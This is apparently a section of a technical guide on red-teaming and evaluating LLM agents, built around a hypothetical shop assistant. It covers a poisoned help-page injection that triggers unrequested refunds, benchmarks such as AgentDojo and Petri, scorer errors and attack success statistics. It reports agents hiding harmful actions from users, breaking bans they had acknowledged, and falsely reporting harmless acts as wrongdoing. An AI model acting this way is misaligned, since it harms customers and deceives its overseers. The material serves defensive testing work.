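OWASP also suggests planting attacks in documents that rank low in the search, forging a document's author or date to see whether the system gives it more weight, and deleting a page to check that it disappears from the index and any stored results. Outdated pages can mislead customers even without an attacker. For example, the assistant might still quote the shop's old return period two days after the shop shortened it.

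### A poisoned help page

Suppose the shop publishes customers' tips on its help pages. The threat model is a rival who wants the shop to lose money and can submit a tip like anyone else. The tester submits a tip about descaling kettles that also tells AI assistants to refund $20 to anyone who asks about the subject. She then runs 100 test chats with ordinary kettle questions, each from a test customer with a separate order. Any refund the customer didn't request counts as a failure. All the numbers are invented.

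| Stage | Where the tester looks | Result | What could stop the attack here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tip reaches the help page | The published page | It appears | A colleague who reads tips before publication |
| The page enters the index | The search index | It appears | A rule that keeps customers' tips out of the index |
| The search returns the tip | The search log | 60 of 100 chats | A filter on retrieved text, or a lower ranking for tips |
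| The model requests a refund | The log of tool calls | 12 of those 60 | The model's training and its system prompt |
| The payment software pays | The refund record | 3 of those 12 | A rule that every refund needs a return request from the customer |

The attack succeeded three times in 100 chats. A tester who had read only the replies would have got a different answer, because five replies mentioned a refund but the shop had paid in only one of those chats. In the other two successful attacks, the shop paid the customer $20, but the reply gave advice about vinegar and didn't mention the payment.

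The $20 limit didn't block any refunds because none exceeded it. The payment software declined nine requests only because those test orders were more than 30 days old. It might have paid all twelve if the orders had been newer, so the tester should repeat the test with recent orders.

The rule in the last row is probably the strongest fix, since it doesn't depend on how the next malicious tip is worded, while a filter has to recognise each one. The tester should also run the same 100 chats with a harmless version of the tip. Any unrequested refunds in that run have a cause other than the malicious tip, and the replies will show whether the assistant can still explain how to descale a kettle.

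### Reading success from the state of the system

The refund test has the three parts of a test case defined in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026): a goal (an unrequested refund), a starting state (an order without refunds) and a program that checks the outcome. That paper leaves the agent's reasoning out of the verdict because safety depends on what the agent did, not what it planned. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) likewise doesn't count an attack as successful when the agent agrees to do harm, or tries to, unless there is evidence of the effect.

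Tian and colleagues compared models' text responses with the effects of their actions by giving them two versions of each task, one in plain text and one in a sandbox with working tools. Across 12,000 matched pairs, models failed the text test in 1,834, but only 56 of those also involved harm in the sandbox. In another 291 pairs, models passed the text test but caused harm in the sandbox. The text test was therefore a poor predictor of what happened in the sandbox. This doesn't mean the text judge overlooked 291 harmful actions, because the two versions were separate runs with different prompts and tools.

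Attackers may also make the agent's reply look normal. In a competition that Gray Swan describes, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its reply. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models.

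Checking the final state isn't quite enough either. If the assistant pays $20 and then takes it back, the final balance is correct. *HAS-Bench* (2026) and *V³AST-Bench* (2026) both count an unsafe action even if the agent later corrects it. *V³AST-Bench* also treats a case as unresolved, rather than safe, if evidence is missing. The shop's script should therefore read the whole payment history, but it will still find only the problems its author thought of. For example, a script that adds up refunds won't detect that the assistant has cancelled the customer's order.

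### AgentDojo, Inspect and Petri

AgentDojo is the most common reference point for injection tests on agents. It simulates office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal. The malicious text goes where outsiders could plausibly write, such as in the body of an email (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Fixed programs inspect the simulated accounts to see whether the attack worked. AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary request to test whether the agent can carry it out.

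Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026). The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds. An agent can complete both tasks in the same run, so the last two figures may add up to more than 100%. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that the attack check requires the right details in the tool call, and adds a looser count that includes attempts with wrong or incomplete details. The two counts differ much as the shop's twelve requests and three payments do.

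Results on AgentDojo depend heavily on who wrote the attacks. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's guardrails together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. But in *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that guardrails can do well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and much worse against new ones. They had a language model rewrite the injections over six rounds, telling it only whether each one worked. A filter called PIGuard had blocked all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten ones had a success rate of 28.0%.

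Attack success also depended on the user's request. When the request left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list", the rewritten attacks got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the request spelled everything out. An injected task on a to-do list looks like any other task, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect. Three defences that instead restricted the agent's actions kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request, though one also made the agent considerably worse at its ordinary work.

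Stronger models are harder to attack. Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP, the tree search from the previous layer, to write injections. It succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and about 5% against GPT-5. Injections they had optimised on small models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker would probably need access to the target itself.

AgentDojo's tasks are also simpler than much real work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, and the average task takes about three and a half steps. The simulated documents rarely contain useful instructions, so a defence can score well even if it blocks every instruction in them. In the shop, such a defence would also block the help page's instruction to ask for an order number. Li and colleagues built longer tasks that depend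 on useful instructions like this one. On these tasks, PIGuard and a similar filter reduced the agents' success at their ordinary work to nearly zero.

Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute, runs tests that the user supplies. It runs the agent's tool calls in a sandbox, typically a container (a sealed-off environment on a computer), and a scorer can then examine the files there. The shop could build a small copy of its order and payment systems in the sandbox and run the kettle test against it.

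*From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared how well agents judged proposed actions with how well they performed when given working tools. It ran 100 cases with each of three combinations of model and agent software, two of which used Inspect. When the agents received all the evidence and a proposed action, they judged correctly in 95% to 99% of cases whether it was allowed. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they got only 28% to 52% of the same cases right. All the proposed actions were valid, so the first result doesn't show that the agents could recognise a forbidden one. Sandbox results also depend on how realistic the sandbox is. If a copy of a shop has only twelve orders and no angry customers, the test doesn't show how the agent would handle a busier shop with complaints.

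Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests a model without needing a working copy of its tools. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the result of every tool call. A judge model then scores the transcript. By the release, Anthropic's researchers had tried 111 descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean.

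A tester could use Petri to simulate a warehouse, a bank and a furious supplier in one afternoon. But no money moves, even in a test account, so the verdict has to come from the transcript. The auditor may also contradict itself, for instance by inventing an order it had earlier described as lost, and the target may recognise the situation as a test. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentSafety*, criticise earlier benchmarks for using simulated environments and unrealistic tools. Petri seems best for finding ideas that the shop can then try in a sandbox with a real refund record.

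### How far PyRIT reaches into an agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's June 2026 evaluation of PyRIT for agents put the tool's coverage at more than 95% for core red-teaming work, 80% for agent tests that depend on prompts and replies, and 40% for checking the behaviour of the whole system. These figures look more like judgments than measurements, but the reasons for them are clear. PyRIT couldn't observe which tools an agent called or what was in its memory. It tested a single target at a time, so it didn't cover agents that work together, and it had no built-in way to detect drift in behaviour over a long task.

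*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October, describes PyRIT as able to score tool calls instead of text. This can be reconciled with the Cloud Security Alliance's account. The Alliance also thought PyRIT could be connected to an agent's records, but it counted this as extra engineering and tested a version from before the 1.0 release. As with Promptfoo, the shop can write such a connection itself but shouldn't expect the tool to include one.

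The evaluation's sample test plan shows what happens without such a connection. It sends 20 messages for memory poisoning and 20 for tool misuse, each in a single turn. The memory messages claim that the model was given some permission in the past, but no test writes to a memory and returns to it later. A judge model checks whether the reply is a refusal, so an agent that refused in its reply but made the payment anyway would pass. Under the plan, a well-guarded model should fail on fewer than 5% of the messages, but even with no failures in 20, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

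### The software around the model

An agent needs software that gives the model its context, carries out its tool calls and controls when the agent stops. Researchers also call this software a harness, but it is different from an evaluation harness. *AutoRedClaw* reports clear differences in security between agents with different harnesses.

The *attacking* agent's harness also matters. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Lasso ran 1,000 automated attacks with five attacker models and two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well with both harnesses, but Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in about 1% of attacks with one and 24% with the other, using the same prompt, tools and targets. The researchers traced this difference to a translation problem between the harness and the model that cut many attacks short. A shop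 that had tested its assistant using Kimi-K2.6 with the first harness might have concluded that the assistant was very secure, when the attacks were mostly ending early.

An independent check found that more than half of the attacks that Lasso's attackers reported as successful had failed.

The harness also affects ordinary performance. *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness improved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, about as much as choosing the best model. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), even two configurations of one harness, one of which shortened older tool results as the conversation grew, gave different results on coding tasks. A change like that might remove the line showing the shop's agent that a customer has already had her refund. The shop should therefore rerun its tests when it updates the harness, even if the model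 stays the same.

### Containing the test

Testers have to assume that an agent might do harm during a test. *HarnessRisk* (2026) describes a cautious setup in which every run starts in a new environment with fake passwords and simulated email, payment and messaging services. These services record what the agent does without touching any real account. Each test case also has its own list of permitted tools and network connections.

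Network rules depend on whom the tester wants to protect. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing agents on ordinary computer tasks, lets agents reach the public internet but blocks private addresses. Agents that browse the web need this access, and blocking private addresses protects the operator's internal network. In a red-team test, the same rules would leave everyone outside that network exposed to harmful actions by the agent. An attacker model with its own tools needs the same restrictions as the target.

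A warning in the prompt cannot replace closing the connection, because an agent may acknowledge a ban and still break it, as some did in *REDAgentBench*.

Even the shop's modest tests could reach outsiders. If its test copy uses the real mail server and real customers' addresses, 100 people may receive a message about a refund for a kettle they never bought. The tester should put the poisoned tip only in the test index and search the live index afterwards to make sure it isn't there.

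## Judging whether an attack succeeded

A tester can check the payment record to see whether the assistant paid a refund. But an invented return rule or a rude joke appears only in the reply, so the tester needs a scorer that evaluates text.

### Four kinds of scorer

A scorer can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss an attack that worked (a false negative). The invented examples in this table concern the customer who wants a refund for a worn swimsuit.

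| Scorer | Input | Decision rule | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | The reply | The reply contains a set phrase, or contains no refusal phrase | "We will refund you if the swimsuit is faulty" | "You'll have your money back by Friday" |
| Trained classifier | Usually the request and the reply | A score above a threshold | Gibberish, which the training examples didn't include | A promise inside three paragraphs about washing out salt water |
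| Judge model | The request, the reply and grading instructions | A yes, or a rating above a threshold | A long, friendly explanation of refunds that promises nothing | A refusal, followed by "just this once" |
| Human reviewer | The same, plus a written guide and any records | A label from the guide, often by majority vote | A refund that the reviewer doesn't know a manager approved | A promise in the last line of the day's ninetieth chat |

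String matching often counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of the resulting errors. Asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, the model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The scorer counted this warning as a success because it contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

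Such errors can greatly distort a result. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared keyword matching with GPT-4 as a judge model on 100 replies that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 92 replies, and keyword matching agreed with them on 62. Each method missed 13.2% of the successful attacks, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless replies, while keyword matching wrongly flagged 53.2%. These rates imply that 38 attacks had succeeded, and that GPT-4 would have reported 36 successes and keyword matching 66.

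A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can fail on replies that don't resemble them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classifier that flagged replies containing only the marker for an unknown word or for the end of a text. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), researchers added harmless text to harmful replies, and several classifiers missed more of them. Even the most robust classifier's false negative rate rose by 24 percentage points in one test. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models with extra training, so they are not clearly distinct from judge models.

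Judge models handle unexpected wording better, but they can count a reply as a success just because it is on the same topic as the request. In another example from Davis and colleagues, a judge model counted an attack as successful even though the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection and the reply explained how to investigate a hacked wallet.

Human reviewers also need a definition of a harmful reply. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had to count a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would never work. Another team could reasonably label such replies harmless. Human review also takes extra effort to set up, since CSET found that none of the tools it surveyed explicitly supported it.

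### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, checked how well the tools' own scorers worked. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on insecure and malicious code, against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The attacks used more than 5,000 prompts in total, and the researchers labelled 1,045 results by hand. This table lists the features they found in the late-2024 versions, such as garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2.

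| | garak | Giskard | PyRIT | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main kind of scorer | String matching | Judge model | Judge model | Pattern matching |
| Connects to guardrail software | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supports several languages | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lets users customise attacks | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tailors attacks automatically to a description | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gives a reason for each verdict | No | Yes | Yes | No |
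| Tests for insecure code | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Prompts in the comparison | 3,947 | 190 | 330 | 1,008 |

Four tools reported very different success rates for jailbreaks on GPT-4o: 55% for garak, 48.6% for CyberSecEval, 9% for PyRIT and 7.8% for Giskard. The tools used different attacks as well as different scorers, so nobody can tell from these figures alone which tool was most accurate.

The hand labels revealed errors in all four tools. The worst case was garak's test of Command R with prompts that invite a biased or toxic continuation. The margin of error was 26%, larger than the 23% success rate garak had reported. Brokman and colleagues equate that margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

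Some scoring errors turned on a single word or punctuation mark. One scorer treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had said it was happy to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because a name wasn't followed by the colon it expected. The judge models made stranger errors. One classified half of a two-part reply as harmful but passed the whole reply because the other half was a refusal. In a Giskard test, a model made up a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems, and the scorer then marked a good refusal as a failure.

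Brokman and colleagues conclude that the judge models in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable than string matching. For jailbreaks, the error margins they report for the four targets average about 15% for garak, 13% for CyberSecEval, 9% for Giskard and 6% or 7% for PyRIT. (Two of PyRIT's margins appear as 0.01% and 0.03%, which look like fractions misprinted as percentages.) But Giskard's jailbreak tests used no language model, so only PyRIT's figure supports the conclusion for jailbreaks. Each scorer also graded replies to its own tool's attacks, which may have been easier or harder to judge. The researchers left out ambiguous replies, so the errors in ordinary use were probably larger.

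One proposal is for regulators to set a minimum accuracy for scorers. A scanner whose scorer fell below that minimum for some kind of vulnerability wouldn't qualify to test for it, however many attacks the scanner contained.

The table is now history. garak can translate its attacks, for example, and PyRIT has its own scanner.

### What garak and PyRIT now publish

CSET found nothing about the reliability of AI scorers in the documentation of the tools it surveyed. PyRIT and garak now provide reliability figures for some of their AI scorers.

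According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the project tests detectors on replies that people and language models have labelled. It measures precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are real successes, and recall, the share of real successes that the detector flags. It then ranks detectors by F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with an F1 above 0.8 counts as excellent, and one at 0.2 or below as critical. With at least 50 labelled replies, garak also calculates a confidence interval by redrawing the sample 10,000 times. Some detectors have no score yet. A low F1 can be misleading for a detector that searches for a fixed marker, since it may find the marker every time it appears and still miss successful attacks that don't contain it.

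F1 does not take into account how many harmless replies the scorer correctly counts as failed attacks. For a success rate, the scorer's **sensitivity** and **specificity** are more useful. Sensitivity (the same as recall) is the share of successful attacks that the scorer counts as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures. garak's file lists them as "hit recall" and "pass recall".

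Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* explains that PyRIT ties a scorer's figures to a code computed from the scorer's type, prompts, model, temperature (a setting for randomness) and other settings, so the figures no longer apply if any of these changes. The published examples in this table, which both use GPT-4o, show why this matters. The specificity is calculated from the other published figures.

| What the scorer asks | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
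|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply a refusal? (Anything else counts as a success) | 83% | 96% | 72% |
| Is a statement about the reply true? | 81% | 70% | 92% |

The two scorers are almost equally accurate, but the first counts many failed attacks as successes and the second misses almost a third of the successes. How well a scorer agrees with people also depends on the subject. Microsoft lists a GPT-4o scorer that agreed strongly with people on the severity of violent content, and another scorer whose agreement on software exploits was weak.

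### Judge models on attacked replies

Studies of judge models report agreement with people that ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o matched the majority of three experts on 98.3% of replies randomly sampled from each type of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models. An automatic judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other automatic judges did little better than chance.

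Both results can be right. A random sample probably contains many plain refusals, which are easy to score. The second study left these out by labelling only replies that a judge had already flagged, so it shows how judges handle difficult cases but not how many successes that first judge missed.

Difficult cases matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one method in that study, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if a single reply is flagged, so false positives add up, as they do over a long conversation. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They suggest collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. A vote among judges is less promising because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and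 wrong.

The choice of judge model can also change the result. Davis and colleagues ran an attack called I-GCG with three small judge models and the same grading prompts. The reported success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. Some of the gap may come from differences in the attacks themselves, because I-GCG also used the judge while it was running. But the same models also did badly on replies that humans had labeled. On the HarmBench replies, searching for refusal phrases gave an F1 of 0.74, while none of the three models got above 0.65 with a plain yes-or-no question.

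In their alternative, a model first reconstructs the request from the reply alone. It then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. In each of five comparisons, it chooses whether the reconstruction, a decoy, or neither matches the original. The attack counts as successful if the model chooses the reconstruction in most comparisons. This method reduced the spread for I-GCG from 82 percentage points to 12. It rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many incomplete answers because they don't contain enough information to reconstruct the request.

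A better grading prompt may be enough to keep a model grader from being misled by a reply's style. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 600 replies, changed nothing else, and compared the verdicts of eight scorers. When a harmful reply began with a token refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts to "safe". With a stricter prompt that told it to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, it changed 1.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.4% even with the original prompt.

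Trained classifiers varied just as much. When an added sentence presented harmful replies as course material, Llama Guard 4 passed 12.3% of those it had previously caught, while no added sentence changed gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's results by more than 1.2%. The keyword scorer marked every refusal that began with "Here is the information you asked for." as harmful. Anyone testing an assistant that opens every reply with a cheerful phrase should check how that phrase affects the scorer.

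### Correcting the success rate

If a team knows its scorer's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the observed success rate. The scorer flags some of the real successes and, by mistake, some of the failures:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

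*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the shop's judge model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 12% of the attacks before a fix and 6% after it:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75 = 1.3%

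After the fix, the observed rate fell to half its earlier value and the corrected rate to a seventh. This judge would flag 5% of replies even if every attack failed, so most of the 6% it flagged after the fix were false alarms.

The corrected figures look more exact than they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the hand labels. If the shop scored 1,000 replies each time and measured the judge's errors on 100 successful and 100 failed attacks, the 95% intervals would run from about 2% to 15% before the fix and from 0% to 6.5% after it. The improvement is more certain than either figure, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates both times.

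Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most attacks fail. Before the fix, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels would assign about 3.7 to failed attacks for each one assigned to a successful attack.

### When the correction fails

The biggest danger is that the judge's error rates differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that attackers can break 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but its measured success rates are 60% for the first system, where it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and 46% for the second, where it has 0.76 and 0.84. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't make two success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

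The shop could run into this after a model update. Suppose the true rate stays at 9.3%, but the new model words its refusals so sympathetically that the judge's specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.90, which raises the observed rate to 16.5%. If the tester still uses the old specificity, the corrected rate is 15.4%, and the shop may reject a model that is no worse than the last one.

Using one set of judge error rates for two targets can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points better at biology than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

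The judge in that example was poor, which by itself magnifies errors in the observed rate. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten in the corrected rate. If the two add up to 1, the judge flags successes and failures at the same rate, and no correction is possible. The formula can also give a negative rate if the observed rate is below the expected false-alarm rate. The shop can report this as zero, but should first check whether the specificity still applies.

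*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges for agents that handle transactions, argues that a 0% attack success rate from a judge with low sensitivity sets no upper limit on the true rate without separate human checks. It also warns against mixing units. If testers count the conversations in which an attack succeeded, they have to measure the judge's sensitivity per conversation too, because a figure for single replies doesn't apply to whole conversations.

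### Validating a scorer on the actual test

Published error rates can help the shop choose a scorer, but the shop still has to measure the scorer's errors on its own replies. The numbers in this procedure are invented.

1. The tester defines success in a short written guide and tries it on a few replies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses four labels: refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. In the shop, non-harmful compliance would include a refund that the rules allow.
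2. She runs the test and draws a sample that includes replies the judge did not flag. If it flagged 120 of 1,000 replies, she might take all 120 and a random 200 of the other 880.
3. Two colleagues label the 320 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements. If they disagree often, the guide needs work before anyone blames the judge.
4. She works out the error rates. Suppose the colleagues find 74 real successes among the flagged replies and 4 among the 200 others. Scaled up to all 880, those 4 become about 18, so about 92 attacks succeeded. The judge's sensitivity is 74 out of 92, or 80%. It correctly passed 862 of the 908 failed attacks, for a specificity of 95%.
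5. She checks how much depends on a few labels. If her colleagues had found 8 missed successes instead of 4, the sensitivity would have been 68%. If the difference matters for a decision, she has more of the unflagged replies labelled.
6. She repeats the calculation for each target and each main technique. A judge that works well in English may miss a promise in Welsh.
7. She reads the judge's mistakes and improves the grading prompt. The new prompt then needs a fresh labelled sample, since she wrote it to fix errors in the old one.
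8. She reports the observed rate, sensitivity, specificity and corrected rate with its interval, and saves the judge's exact configuration. If the sum of sensitivity and specificity is close to 1, she gives examples of successful attacks and makes no claim about how common they are.
9. She draws a new sample when the judge or the assistant's model changes.

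## Attack success rates and when they can be compared

Suppose the shop is choosing between two models for its assistant. One provider reports an attack success rate of 5% and the other reports 40%. The first provider made one attempt at each misbehavior it tried to cause, while the second made up to 50 and counted a success if any of them worked. If each attempt on the second model had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 39.5% of the time, so the model with the 40% rate may well be the safer one.

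### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons have this problem, and they use a medical trial as an analogy. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. The researchers can call the new treatment better only if the results generalise to other patients and survival is a sensible measure of "better". If they had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the conclusion, however many patients took part.

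An attack success rate is also an estimate of something beyond the test itself. In Chouldechova and colleagues' account, a threat model determines what it estimates by specifying three things:

- **Success criteria:** which replies or actions count as failures of the target.
- **A distribution of goals:** what attackers might want, and how often each goal comes up.
- **The conditions of attack:** what the attacker knows, can change and can afford.

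The attack success rate also depends on how the tester combines repeated attempts. Many published rates are the percentage of goals reached, rather than the percentage of single attacks that worked. A goal may count as reached if one attempt out of 50 worked, so a team can raise its success rate just by allowing more attempts.

Two attack success rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its own quantity. Scorer errors can violate the second condition, especially if they differ between targets.

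Badly chosen goals can also make attack success rates misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one of them would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering a harmless question should not count as a successful attack.

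Comparisons between categories of risk are also unreliable, because one category may contain easier requests. If the shop's assistant tells rude jokes in 60% of tests and leaks addresses in 5%, the difference may arise because the tester wrote weak requests for addresses. The comparison would mean more if both sets of requests came from real customers' chats, since the rates would then reflect what happens in the shop.

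Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the provider has trained its new model on the test messages, the new model may score better without being safer. Sometimes a fair comparison needs different procedures. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, tests for toxic speech in Canada need different wording in English and French but the same definition of toxic speech.

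### One reply against 392

Success rates against the same model can differ widely between attack methods. In an older study, Huang and colleagues proposed a jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how a model chooses each next word. They reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

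The researchers generated one reply per request for GCG. For their own method, they generated 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 replies will include at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the researchers would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG built along the way for each request.

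Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings mattered apart from the number of attempts. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. For the 13B model, the success rate of a single reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 attempts, many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once. On the smaller 7B model, the single-reply rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves may have had some effect.

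Repeating an unmodified request can work about as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. One large comparison gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but tried the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

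A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and a customer typing into the shop's chat can't change the temperature. But *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded with one reply each, but with 100 replies each, a judge model counted at least one success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers, reading the replies informally, put the figure at about 42%. A search for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent replies as successes.

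This is another reason to give the shop's plain-request control as many attempts as the attack.

### What repeated attempts do to a rate

If each attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 2% chance per attempt, 50 attempts succeed for 1 − 0.98^50 = 64% of goals. But an average of 2% doesn't mean that every goal has a 2% chance. The targets in this invented table all have the same single-attempt rate:

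| How the chances are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| Half the goals have 4%, the rest none | 2% | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| One goal in 50 always works, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

One attempt per goal isn't enough to distinguish these targets. The shop has one bug to fix in the last row, while an attacker who keeps trying in the first row will eventually get almost anything.

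Repeated attempts on real targets tend to raise the success rate, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections against that November 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt in every case had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% with ten attempts and more than 99% with 100. Some cases must have been much harder than others, or the later attempts must have been too similar to the earlier ones to add as much.

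The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained attacker model with a crude method that randomly changes letters and capitalisation. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the crude method had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

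Nguyen and colleagues found that two attacks on Vicuna, an open model, switched rank when the test rules changed. At first, an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story got one reply per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while an attack that keeps rewording the request got up to 25 replies and succeeded on 64%. When each attack could use at most five replies, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The new rules also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers ran each version only once.

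Running thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method takes each goal's observed rate and applies the formula above, but it treats a goal that failed 100 times as impossible. They instead assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. From *n* attempts per goal, they estimate a number α, which governs how quickly the remaining goals give way, and calculate:

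share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n / N)^α

If an attack has failed on 40% of goals after 100 attempts at each, and α is 0.3, it should still fail on about 0.40 × 0.1^0.3 = 20% after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

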